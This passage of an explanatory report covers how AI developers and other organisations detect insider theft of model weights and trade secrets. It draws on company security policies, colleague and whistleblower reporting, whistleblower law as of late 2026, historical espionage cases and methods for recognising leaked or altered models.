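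Anthropic expected its limits to become low enough "over time" that a thief could hardly remove the weights before being noticed, which implies that they were not yet that low in May 2025. It said that introducing the controls had forced it to work out how data leaves its systems, and that this had already improved detection. That is plausible, since a company has to identify its legitimate transfers before it can list them. Anthropic did not publish the size of the limits or the share of test transfers it caught.

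The ASL-3 standard also does not cover theft by the insiders best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version then in force, promised protection against "basic" insiders but not against sophisticated ones or those working for a state. It defined a sophisticated insider as one who has access to systems that process the weights, or can request it. The promise therefore did not cover an engineer with a legitimate reason to handle the weights, even if the theft itself took little skill. Two-person approval and metering still apply to that engineer and might well catch the theft, but Anthropic did not claim that these controls would.

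Since then Anthropic has moved its security plans into a separate document, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The policy describes the roadmap's goals as public targets that are "not hard commitments". The public version leaves out some passages, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about current protections. All full-time employees can read the full version, which helps them hold the company to its plans, but the redactions offer no protection against insiders.

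OpenAI's public descriptions are more general. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* quotes the company as saying it relies on access controls, egress controls and monitoring, along with an insider-risk programme. In a 2025 statement on its security, OpenAI says that nobody gets access to its models without its direct approval, and that it monitors and audits that access. An earlier OpenAI post, *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, says that anyone who wants to open storage holding weights in the research environment needs approval from several people, and that the permission expires after a set period.

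According to press reports from mid-2025, OpenAI blocks connections from its computers to the outside world unless someone has approved them, a system Futurism calls "deny-by-default." Like a list of legitimate transfers, this system makes attempts to make unapproved connections stand out. AI News, citing the Financial Times, says the company also keeps some of its technology on offline computers.

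Zafar, in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI dismissed some members of its insider-risk team, which works to stop weights and other secrets from reaching outsiders. OpenAI confirmed that it had changed the team. It may have replaced the staff or reorganised their work, so the dismissals don't necessarily mean that monitoring got worse. They do show why it is hard for outsiders to evaluate a company's statement that it has an insider programme.

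Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each dangerous capability. For models that could greatly help people carry out cyberattacks or build certain weapons, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's level 2. Examples include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks and attack exercises. The framework recommends RAND's level 3 once a model has substantially accelerated AI research. Google DeepMind says the measures at that level may include preventing any one person from getting access alone and keeping data from leaving.

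The framework leaves Google DeepMind considerable freedom. The company follows RAND's goals for each level but not RAND's lists of measures, so "level 3" need not mean a 1% limit on output or a group of 20 people who can make copies. The company may also accept weaker security than the framework recommends, for instance if it judges that its protection matches what other developers give similar models. If every developer reasoned this way, none would have to be the first to strengthen its security.

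### Stated policy and tested performance

A published policy is evidence of what a company intends to do, but to judge whether its monitoring would catch an insider, outsiders would need to know what happened when somebody tried to get past it. Anthropic says that it hires specialists to carry out simulated attacks, and that outside auditors examined an early design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Google DeepMind says that Google's security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in. Neither company's document gives the results of these tests.

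Anthropic also holds several security certifications, which are better evidence than a company's own description because an outside auditor has checked that certain controls exist. But an auditor can confirm that a system requires two approvals without finding out how often the second person rejects a bad request. Anthropic also wrote in its report that it still had to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Exceptions are normal in a large company, but each one is a transfer or an account that may not trigger the usual alert.

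Outsiders who doubt these claims have little evidence to test them against. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argues that Anthropic falls short of its own standard. The dispute is partly about which people the standard covers and partly about how good the protection is. Neither side can settle the second question in public without test results. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concludes that Google DeepMind's approach still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

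Some outside checks are now possible. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request an external review of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has an appendix on the security of model weights, so a review could cover the subject. The trust had not requested one when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An Illinois bill goes further by requiring annual third-party audits of AI developers' security safeguards, according to CPO Magazine. The value of these audits will depend largely on whether auditors test the safeguards, for example by trying to move a file, or only read documents.

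RAND's security level 3 includes a test in which an outside team receives an ordinary employee's credentials and tries to reach the weights. At level 4, testers repeatedly try to take the weights out, both by hand and with automated tools. A useful published result would give the number of attempts, the share that raised an alert, and how much data had left before someone acted on the alert.

If a developer caught all 20 independent attempts at theft in a test, its true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. The result would apply only to the kinds of theft the testers had tried. It would still be far more informative than a list of controls, and the developer could publish it without revealing its thresholds or the paths it monitors.

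## Reports from colleagues and whistleblowers

Access logs and egress meters cover only what happens on a company's systems. Colleagues see much of the rest, including who takes phone calls outside the building, who asks about projects unrelated to their work, and who keeps talking about a start-up. Tips are the first sign of fraud in 43% of cases, and more than half of those tips come from employees. But a colleague's observation helps only if the colleague finds it odd enough to mention and it reaches an investigator who follows it up.

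### What colleagues notice, and why they keep quiet

In ACFE's 2026 study, 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural red flag. This figure is less useful than it looks, because examiners recorded the behaviour after they knew who was guilty, and many honest people behave the same way. If 84% of thieves and 20% of everyone else show some warning sign, then at the invented developer with 5,000 staff and two thieves, about 1,000 people show one, and fewer than two of them are thieves. A company that asked staff to report anyone who seemed unhappy or secretive would learn almost nothing about theft, and many of the reports would simply name unpopular colleagues.

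Specific observations are much more useful, especially when they contradict a record. For example, the Google intern who scanned Linwei Ding's badge for him gave an account that contradicted the badge record.

Most colleagues who stay silent probably don't realise that what they know matters. They are more likely to see someone reading documents outside their job, or lying about a trip, than to see a theft, and they can usually think of an innocent explanation. They may also like the person, or assume that the security team already knows. Reporting carries an immediate risk for the colleague, who may have to go on working beside someone they accused wrongly, while the company gets the benefit.

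### From a report to an inquiry

Staff who use a formal reporting system now mostly write instead of phoning. Of the fraud tips made through such systems, 46% came by web form, 34% by email and 23% by telephone hotline (some people used more than one). Many people never use the formal system and tell someone at work instead. ACFE found that in 32% of these cases they told their direct supervisor first, and no other kind of recipient accounted for more than 15%.

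A company therefore needs to train its managers as well as set up a web form. A supervisor who hears that a valued engineer is copying odd files may be reluctant to act for fear of losing the engineer, or may ask the engineer about it directly, which gives a thief time to delete evidence. ACFE recommends training all staff in what to do if they receive such a report. According to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*, 71% of employee whistleblowers had received fraud training. The article doesn't give the share of all employees who had received it. If that share were far lower, the 71% figure would be good evidence for training.

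Some cases are lost at each step between a colleague's observation and an inquiry. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 60% chance that some colleague notices something specific about a given thief, a 40% chance that this colleague tells anyone, a 70% chance that the report reaches an investigator, and a 50% chance that the investigator then finds the theft. The chance of catching the thief this way is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 8%. If every report reached an investigator, it would rise to 12%. If instead twice as many colleagues spoke up, it would rise to about 17%.

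People also report innocent colleagues. If investigators at this developer receive 50 reports of possible theft a year, only about one every three years will concern a real thief, or roughly one report in 150. That is not much better than the one in 209 for the behaviour analytics in the earlier example, but investigators have 50 reports to check instead of more than 1,250 alerts. One investigator could spend four days on each report and question the person who made it.

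Good triage begins by separating what the colleague saw from what they concluded. Logs can confirm "He plugged in a drive on Tuesday evening" but not "I think he's selling our code." The investigator can then look for an ordinary explanation, such as a new assignment, without alerting the person, and can check whether the logs show anything similar in earlier months. The company should decide on an interview only after these checks, and should tell as few people as possible throughout. Organisations often find this difficult. After the frauds in ACFE's study came to light, management learned of them in 64% of cases, internal audit in 45% and human resources in 31%. Telling these groups does little harm once an inquiry is over, but during one, any of these people might be a friend of the suspect.

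### What the hotline figures mean

ACFE uses "hotline" for any formal reporting mechanism, including a web form. It found a median loss of $100,000 at organisations with a hotline and $150,000 at those without one. The median fraud lasted 11 months with a hotline and 17 months without. The study compares different organisations, which also differ in other ways, so these figures don't establish that a hotline cuts losses by a third.

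Companies with hotlines tend to be larger. CFO Brew reports that 73% of companies have hotlines, but only 24% of those with fewer than 100 employees do. Size probably explains only part of the gap, though, since the median loss at those small organisations was $126,000, well below $150,000.

A company that pays for a hotline probably also has auditors and managers who check the accounts. ACFE associates management review with 55% lower losses, data monitoring with 53% and surprise audits with 50%. If these three controls and the hotline each reduced losses independently, a company with all four would lose 93% less than a company with none, which is hard to believe. More likely, the same well-run companies appear in all four comparisons.

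A hotline can also lower the median loss without making any fraud smaller. Suppose a company without a hotline discovers three frauds, of $100,000, $150,000 and $400,000. Its median loss is $150,000. If a hotline had also revealed two frauds of $20,000 and $50,000, the median would have been $100,000.

Hotlines probably still help by making reports easier, and they cost little compared with a monitoring system. But the gain in speed matters less for an AI developer than it seems to, because someone who copies a set of weights in a weekend has finished long before detection, whether that takes 11 months or 17. Colleague reports are more likely to help against an insider who steals repeatedly for years.

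### Ana Montes and the report that led nowhere for four years

Ana Montes worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies intelligence to the US military, from 1985 until her arrest on 21 September 2001, and spied for Cuba throughout. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005) describes how she avoided attention. She believed the DIA could trace what employees did on their computers, so she searched only for topics she could explain as part of her job. When investigators renewed her security clearance in 1991, five colleagues and supervisors spoke well of her.

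In February 1996 Cuban fighter jets shot down two small planes flown by a Cuban exile group. Montes, by then a leading analyst of Cuba, joined a task force at the Pentagon the next day. According to a coworker, who had heard the story second-hand, she took a phone call, became visibly agitated and went home at 8 p.m. instead of 10. Montes later said she had been exhausted. The day before the attack she had arranged for US officials to meet members of a think tank that had organised a tour of Cuba. After the attack, a representative of the think tank told the press that the US government shared the blame.

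The coworker suspected that Cuban intelligence had staged these events with Montes's help, and reported this to the DIA in April 1996. A DIA agent interviewed Montes on 13 November. She relaxed when she realised that he was asking about the shooting, and she answered all his questions satisfactorily. Others who knew about the meeting confirmed her account, and the agent could not substantiate the allegation. Her clearance was due for renewal at the time, and the staff who completed the renewal in March 1997 found no concerns either. She then gained access to more secret programmes.

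The DIA acted on the report, which many organisations would not have done. It then made a mistake similar to Google's with Ding in December 2023. In both cases investigators tested only the specific suspicion raised and stopped once they had an acceptable explanation. The coworker was right to doubt Montes, though his theory about the shooting may well have been wrong. Still, the DIA could hardly have thoroughly investigated every analyst whose colleague disliked their politics, and a wider search of Montes's computer use might not have helped, given how careful she was.

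The report became useful in 2000, when the FBI had been looking for an unidentified Cuban agent for about two years. According to CNN (2016), Scott Carmichael, the DIA officer who had interviewed Montes in 1996, heard that the suspect had once travelled to the US naval base at Guantanamo Bay. He looked up a list of DIA employees and connected the suspect to Montes. He had left the interview feeling that she was hiding something, but didn't know what. CNN's account begins with Carmichael wondering why Montes had left the Pentagon early, but the official review shows that a coworker had raised the matter first.

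Under the definitions used for the cases at AI developers, partner intelligence was the first signal in the inquiry that caught Montes, because the FBI's search started it. The colleague's report supplied a name to compare with the FBI's profile. This worked because one man remembered an interview from four years earlier and still worked at the agency, which, according to the review, struggled to keep skilled investigators. A developer should keep unproven reports where a later investigator can find them. Keeping them is unfair to people who were wrongly accused, so access to old reports should be strictly limited, and each should be marked as unsubstantiated.

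The review also criticises the DIA for having no written procedure for such inquiries. When its agents began to focus on Montes in September 2000, they approached the FBI informally instead of sending the required written referral. According to the review, this may have delayed her identification. Any delay must have been fairly short, because the two agencies met to discuss the evidence on 13 October. They worked together very well after that. At least 85 Defense Department employees knew of the investigation, but Montes told the reviewers that nobody at the DIA had warned her.

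A DIA agent traced another warning about Montes to an employee who "simply did not care for" her, and established that the FBI was not investigating her at the time. She was nevertheless a spy. Investigators should consider a reporter's motive, but it does not settle whether the report is true.

### Jack Teixeira and the colleagues who did not report enough

In April 2023, police arrested Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts. He had shared top-secret documents, including intelligence on the war in Ukraine, with a group on the social media site Discord. He later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

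The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit following unauthorized disclosure*, released on 11 December 2023, describes the inspector general's investigation into the unit's conduct, which was separate from the criminal case. Stars and Stripes (2023) reports that members of the unit knew Teixeira was seeking out intelligence and failed to take proper action, but that there was no evidence his supervisors knew he was passing it on. The inspector general also found that some of those who knew most held back details because they feared security officials would overreact.

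Teixeira's colleagues had seen unexplained reading, which is the kind of evidence colleagues usually have, and they would have needed to report it without knowing where the material went. A rule to report repeated access to material outside a person's job would have covered what they saw, but a rule to report leaks would not.

According to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord* (2023), the Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, for failing to stop Teixeira. It also removed the wing's commander and took the intelligence group off its mission. Other units can see from this that silence is risky. But people who have already kept quiet for a month may conclude that speaking up now would mean admitting an offence, so a company that punishes silence should treat a late report far more leniently than no report.

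### When the danger is the company's own conduct

A colleague's report normally helps the employer, while a whistleblower's may accuse it, and both can involve the same documents and outsiders. A safety researcher who thinks a model is dangerous may save test results, describe them to an outside expert to check that the worry is reasonable, and write to a regulator. Each of these steps looks like part of a leak to a leak investigator.

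A sincere motive doesn't distinguish whistleblowing from harmful disclosure. Ana Montes, a US intelligence analyst, gave secrets to Cuba because she thought US policy in Latin America was immoral. A company can't excuse a disclosure just because the employee believed in it, or assume that an employee who believes in a cause is disloyal. Better questions are what the person disclosed, who received it, and whether a less damaging disclosure would have served the purpose.

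The two kinds of report can also conflict. Suppose a colleague tells the security team that a researcher has copied dangerous-capability results to a personal drive. The colleague is right and has acted properly, but if the researcher was preparing a complaint to a state attorney general, the security team may be investigating a protected disclosure, and the company could break the law by punishing the researcher for it.

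In the best-known dispute over whistleblowing at an AI developer, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law had offered him little protection. He was one of the 13 people who signed the open letter on a right to warn. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that whistleblower laws did not help, because they protect people who report crimes and most of the risks the signatories worried about were legal.

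### The law in December 2026

California addressed part of that complaint with SB 53, a law in force since January 2026 that covers developers of the most capable models. Its central rule, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, bars developers from using policies or contracts to stop covered employees from reporting certain dangers, and from retaliating against those who do. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate.

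The danger need not be illegal, but it must be very large. The law defines catastrophic risk, in a passage Counsel Stack also reproduces, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The risk may come from storing a model as well as from developing or using it. An employee who reported that thieves could easily take the weights of a dangerous model might therefore be protected, though no court seems to have considered the question.

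The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the Californian law protects all employees who report breaches of SB 53 itself. When employees report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, SB 53 protects only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and the institute finds it unclear who belongs to this group. An engineer who maintains the servers and notices that anyone can read the weights may not know whether the law covers them until after they report it. The law also applies only to people with Californian employment contracts. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that people also need protection to warn about lawful work by the federal government, since lawful work can be catastrophic too.

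SB 53's list of recipients does not include journalists or outside researchers. Kokotajlo wanted to be free to warn the public, and the law would not clearly have protected him in doing so. It also omits independent evaluators such as METR, even though some of them now work inside a developer's offices and would understand a technical warning sooner than most officials.

A federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced it in the US Senate in May 2025. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says that it would cover former employees and independent contractors as well as current staff. They could report breaches of federal law, a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, or a security weakness that might let someone steal AI technology.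 The last category matters most for detecting theft, because someone who told the government that a company's weights were badly guarded would be protected without having to show that 50 people might die.

The bill had not become law by early November 2026. Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists 22 groups in favour. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill's sponsors come from both parties, so they could reintroduce it.

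California's law is not entirely secure either. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a separate federal proposal that would replace state laws on frontier AI safety with federal rules. It is uncertain whether the proposal would affect SB 53's protection for whistleblowers, which is part of California's Labor Code.

In the European Union, a 2019 directive on whistleblowers requires companies with at least 50 workers to run a confidential internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Staff may also go straight to a public authority, and they may go to the press if earlier reports led to no proper action or if the public faces imminent danger. Since August 2026 the directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to protect those models adequately against theft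 and attack. The EU's AI Office also takes anonymous reports through an online form. European law therefore protects more people than California's SB 53 and lets them report to more recipients, but it covers only breaches of EU law, while SB 53 can cover dangers that no law yet prohibits.

### What developers must offer their staff

SB 53 also sets a minimum for internal reporting at large developers. According to the text on FindLaw, they must let covered employees anonymously report catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law, and must update the reporter monthly. To update an anonymous reporter, a company needs a system that gives them a case number and password to read replies. The same system would let an investigator ask follow-up questions, such as which evening the reporter saw the drive.

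Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that officers and directors must receive a summary of reports and responses every quarter, and that employees must confirm each year that they have received notice of their rights. The summaries make it harder for a middle manager to hide a report from officers and directors, but they don't help much if the report is about the directors.

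Some developers made promises before the law required any. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy. Reports about the officer in charge of the policy were to go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. That promise goes further than SB 53 because it isn't limited to concerns raised with official recipients. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in 2024. Published policies make it easier to hold a company to its word, but they don't show how many people have used the channels or what happened to them.

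In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, Sayidali and colleagues report. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Almost nobody could prove that this was retaliation, Sayidali and colleagues point out, and OpenAI would find it equally hard to prove that it was not, so employees deciding whether to speak up have to guess which it was.

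### Do leak investigations deter safety reports?

Companies have good reasons to investigate leaks. A press article may be the first sign of a larger loss, and without an inquiry the company can't tell whether the article's source passed on one remark or a whole archive. An inquiry can also clear people under suspicion. Teixeira was sharing secrets with an online group, not whistleblowing, and the harm would have been smaller if someone had investigated his reading earlier. Unexplained leaks can also hurt safety work, because a company that doesn't know who is talking may let fewer researchers and evaluators see sensitive results.

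The evidence that such inquiries deter safety reports comes mostly from employees and their supporters. The 13 signatories of the open letter said that confidentiality agreements had kept them from speaking. The Senate Judiciary Committee argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage disclosures. These statements concern contracts rather than investigations, though either would deter people through fear of what the company might do. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers after the Astra article is more directly relevant, because a colleague who also talks to evaluators could reasonably become more cautious, whether or not OpenAI was right about the three.

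There seem to be no published figures on whether internal reports fall after a leak investigation. Directors of large developers in California could check, because they now receive quarterly summaries of such reports. However, a drop from 12 reports to 6 could easily be chance, since 18 reports split at random between two quarters would leave six or fewer in the second 12% of the time. The content of the reports might reveal more than their number. If staff still report minor problems but no longer report anything that involves an outside contact, they probably think it is unsafe to do so.

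Deterring people from speaking up would also weaken the company's defences against theft. In the invented example, colleagues had an 8% chance of exposing a given thief when 40% of those who noticed something spoke up. If fear of the security team cut that share to 20%, the chance would fall to 4%. The Teixeira findings describe a real case of such fear, in which people withheld details because they expected security officials to overreact to a colleague. Seeing investigators search other people's phones would probably not have reassured them.

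The case for investigating serious leaks is strong. Investigations could plausibly deter safety reports, but this effect hasn't been measured. How the company investigates probably matters more than whether it does. Searching server logs for everyone who opened a particular document will worry few people, but unlocking a personal phone for investigators exposes conversations with lawyers, reporters, regulators and friends, most of which have nothing to do with the leak.

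### Keeping the two purposes apart

As a safeguard, a company can have one team receive reports and another investigate leaks. The intake team would not answer to the head of security. It would tell the investigators about a suspected theft within hours, including what the colleague saw but not the colleague's name. It would send warnings about the company's conduct to someone with the authority to act on them, such as a board committee. If a report described someone copying documents for a regulator, the team would ask a lawyer whether the law protected the copying before telling the investigators.

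Separating the investigator from the witness takes some time and loses some information, because the investigator may misunderstand what the witness saw. It also fails if the files reveal the witness's name. In 1992 Montes used her legal right to request her security records, the DIA released its investigative material to her, and she passed photographs of it to Cuba. A company should assume that the subject of a report may eventually read the file, and keep the reporter's identity somewhere else.

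A second safeguard is to limit searches. Before looking at anyone's messages, investigators would write down which leak they are investigating, whose accounts they need and for which dates. A lawyer outside the investigation would then remove messages to the intake staff, government agencies and the employee's own lawyer. American prosecutors use a similar arrangement, a filter team, when they seize files that may include legal advice. A gap in the record can still suggest that someone contacted a regulator, and a real leaker could hide material in messages that investigators aren't allowed to read. The company can reduce the second risk by letting the lawyer hand over anything that clearly isn't a protected report.

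Safety researchers also need to know in advance which outside contacts the company allows. If a researcher's job includes talking to evaluators, the company can list the approved evaluators, subjects and messaging system. Investigators could then check a contact against those rules instead of having to decide afterwards whether a friendly exchange with another researcher was a breach of trust.

Finally, staff need somewhere outside the company to go when they don't trust anyone inside it. A 2016 US law allows people to disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if they do so solely to report a suspected breach of the law. An employee can therefore share evidence without making it public, which protects the company's secrets better than going to a newspaper. The law doesn't clearly help with dangers that are legal, and few public officials can evaluate a claim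 about a model's abilities. Officials also can't cut a network connection to stop a theft in progress, so a colleague who sees someone copying weights should tell the company's own security team at once. The company should make sure staff feel safe doing so.

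## Tips from outsiders and recognition of stolen models

A thief can copy a secret without anyone outside the company noticing, but usually has to show it to somebody to profit from it. They may offer it to a rival, build a product with it or publish it. The witnesses are then outsiders, often in places where the victim has no logs or staff. Outsiders gave about a third of all tips in the fraud statistics.

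Some thieves know this and avoid showing anything. Collins and colleagues describe two engineers at a telecommunications company who built a prototype almost entirely from their employer's secrets. When they met a consultant to raise money, they refused to let him see it in case he realised it was stolen. They had also kept their names off their start-up's legal papers and used business cards with false names. But they still needed a partner and made several trips to a foreign company to arrange a joint venture.

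### An offer to a rival

In May 2006 PepsiCo received a letter in an official Coca-Cola envelope, postmarked in the Bronx, from someone who called himself Dirk. He claimed to hold a senior position at Coca-Cola and offered to sell confidential information. PepsiCo gave Coca-Cola a copy of the letter on 19 May, according to *Ex-Employee of The Coca Cola Company and Co-Defendant Sentenced* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Georgia, 2007). Coca-Cola immediately contacted the FBI, and an undercover agent began to negotiate with Dirk.

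The letter showed that someone had secrets to sell, but not who was taking them. Dirk was a middleman named Ibrahim Dimson. Phone records led investigators to Joya Williams, an executive administrative assistant at Coca-Cola in Atlanta, and a camera filmed her putting documents into bags at her desk. Because the tip had started the search, Coca-Cola could watch one desk for a few weeks, which is far easier than watching every desk for years.

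The agent paid $30,000 in cash for more documents and a sample of an unreleased product. He later offered $1.5 million for the rest. Police arrested Williams, Dimson and a third conspirator on 5 July, 47 days after PepsiCo's warning. A judge sentenced Williams to eight years in prison and Dimson to five. Prosecutors gave no date for Williams's first theft, so how long her thefts went undetected is unknown.

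PepsiCo had good reasons besides honesty to report the offer. A US buyer faces the same laws as the thief and can't be sure the seller isn't working with the police. American AI developers have the same reasons. A foreign company or intelligence service has less to fear, and if it accepts the offer, the victim hears nothing. Accepted offers rarely become public, so PepsiCo's example doesn't show how often rivals report such offers.

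### Job applicants, suppliers and others

Collins and colleagues describe a senior research engineer who sold secrets for more than five years. This was probably Victor Lee, a scientist at the label maker Avery Dennison. They name nobody, but the payments, the duration and the discovery through a job applicant all match Lee's case. Robenalt's *Avery Dennison*, a law firm's account of the case, explains how the applicant came to reveal the theft.

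Lee began sending secrets to Four Pillars, a Taiwanese label manufacturer, in 1989, and eventually sent nearly 12,000 pages. He also tested some of Four Pillars' adhesives in Avery Dennison's laboratories. In 1996 a Four Pillars employee who knew about Lee accepted a job at Avery Dennison, then suddenly changed his mind after his chairman objected that the hire would expose Four Pillars' trade secrets. Puzzled staff at Avery Dennison called him several times to ask what had happened, and he eventually told them that Four Pillars had a consultant inside Avery Dennison.

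The theft went undetected for about seven years, and it could easily have taken longer to discover, because a recruiter who simply marked the candidate as withdrawn would have learned nothing. AI developers constantly recruit from one another, so their interviewers may hear similar hints. An interviewer can properly ask whether anyone is passing the developer's own secrets to the applicant's employer, but asking how that employer trains its models would invite another theft.

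Avery Dennison then used a decoy. At a meeting in January 1997, staff showed Lee a binder of confidential plans and told him not to copy them. He returned later, switched off the lights, closed the blinds, put on winter gloves and took the binder, while an FBI camera recorded him. He confessed and agreed to help. In a hotel room that September, the FBI filmed the chairman of Four Pillars cutting the confidential stamps off documents Lee had brought him. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the court fined Four Pillars $5 million, the legal maximum. A decoy like this works better against one suspect than against a whole workforce, because investigators can choose something the suspect is likely to want.

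Suppliers learn of thefts in the course of their own work. *United States v. Howley* (Justia, 2013) describes a theft by engineers at Wyko, which made parts for Goodyear's tyre-building machines. Wyko had also agreed to supply a Chinese state-owned company with parts of a kind it had never made, and Goodyear used similar machines to the ones Wyko needed. When Wyko engineers visited a Goodyear factory to make repairs, a guard reminded them that cameras were forbidden, but one of them took photographs with his phone when they were alone for a few minutes. The photographs were emailed to Wyko's design team, and Wyko's IT manager forwarded the email to Goodyear.

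The engineers count as insiders because Goodyear had given them access to its factory as employees of a business partner. The IT manager was their colleague but an outsider to Goodyear, and he reported the theft against his own employer's interests. A contractor that repairs servers for an AI developer might employ someone equally willing to report a theft, but that person would need to know whom to tell.

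Suppliers' bids can also reveal a leak, even if no supplier reports one. Collins and colleagues advise companies to check whether one supplier repeatedly underbids the others by a small margin, since an insider may be telling it the others' bids.

Customers may hear from a former employee who is selling a product much like the company's own, as in one of Shaw and Stock's examples. A journalist may have the stolen material, and a request for comment gives the company some warning before publication. But journalists protect their sources, so their questions can reveal a leak without helping the company find the leaker.

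### Two discoveries that began with resignations

Press reports sometimes credit a tip or a monitoring system with a discovery that began when someone resigned. Fortune (2017) reported that Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, learned of an alleged theft from a misdirected email. In December 2016, a supplier of parts for Waymo's laser sensors had copied a Waymo employee on a message titled "OTTO FILES", which included a drawing of a circuit board that closely resembled Waymo's own. Otto was a start-up led by Anthony Levandowski, a former Waymo manager, and Uber had bought it that August.

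Waymo's (2017) complaint against Uber gives a different order of events. Several employees had left for Otto, which launched quickly and sold itself to Uber for a reported $680 million. Waymo alleges that these events worried it enough to investigate in the summer of 2016. It found that Levandowski had downloaded more than 14,000 files in December 2015, about six weeks before he resigned. Waymo doesn't date this finding but places it before the email.

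By Waymo's account, the departures and the sale first made it suspicious, and it detected the alleged theft through an internal review about eight months after it happened. The email then provided evidence that Uber was using the design, which the download records could not show. Waymo next requested public records from Nevada, where Otto had told regulators that it had built its own system with 64 lasers, and took this as confirmation. These are one party's allegations, but Waymo had little reason to invent an earlier suspicion.

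Waymo says Levandowski had told some coworkers by January 2016 that he planned to "replicate" its technology at a competitor, so one of them could have reported him sooner.

The same confusion surrounds Gary Min, a research chemist who stole documents from DuPont in 2005. According to facts Min acknowledged when he pleaded guilty, his heavy use of DuPont's electronic library began in August 2005, but DuPont discovered it only after he gave notice on 12 December (U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Delaware, *Guilty Plea in Trade Secrets Case*, 2007). TaoSecurity's *Combat Insider Threats with Nontechnical Means* quotes a news story that contradicts this, which said that computer security played a key role and that Min "was spotted when he began accessing" unusual numbers of documents.

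By then Min had downloaded about 22,000 summaries and opened about 16,700 full documents, fifteen times the total for the next heaviest user. Most had nothing to do with his research. DuPont investigated because he resigned, but it learned what he had done from the library's records, so TaoSecurity is only half right to call the detection non-technical. This too was internal review, with a lag of about four months. A monthly list of the heaviest users would probably have exposed him by September.

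DuPont later got help from Victrex, the competitor Min had joined. On about 2 February 2006, Min loaded some 180 DuPont documents onto his Victrex work laptop. DuPont told Victrex about his downloads the next day. Victrex took the laptop on 8 February and later gave it to the FBI. A developer that discovers a theft itself may still need a rival's help to learn where the files went.

### Two leaked models

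A published model attracts attention much faster than a stolen document. Meta announced its LLaMA models in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous forum, and a user proposed adding the link to Meta's web page for the code. A researcher with an official copy compared it with the leaked files and found they matched.

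An exact copy of a model is easy to recognise by its hash, a short code computed from every bit of a file. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. Matching hashes confirmed that the leaked model was LLaMA, but they could not identify the leaker because every approved researcher had received the same files.

In late January 2024, an anonymous account uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Users noticed that it answered much like a model that Mistral offered only through its online service. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old Mistral model. The leaker was not on Mistral's staff, but was an insider if an early customer counts as a business partner.

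Mensch also said that Mistral had built the model on Meta's Llama 2. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) later confirmed from the weights that Miqu derives from Llama 2. This result supports his account but doesn't connect the model to Mistral, so the public evidence for that connection is mainly his statement.

Outsiders recognised both leaked models within days because the leakers had made them free to download. A thief who sells access to an altered copy under a new name is harder to catch.

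### Fingerprinting from the weights

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) lists common ways to alter stolen weights. A thief can train the model further (fine-tuning), remove parts of it (pruning), store its numbers less precisely (quantization) or reorder its internal units. Each alteration changes the hash of the weights, but model fingerprinting relies on similarities that remain.

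When investigators have the suspect model's weights, they can compare its hidden units, the small computing elements inside each layer, with the units in the same positions in the original. The order of the units is arbitrary because training starts from random numbers, so unit 7 in one model has no reason to resemble unit 7 in another. If someone made the second model by fine-tuning the first, however, each unit will usually still resemble the one it came from.

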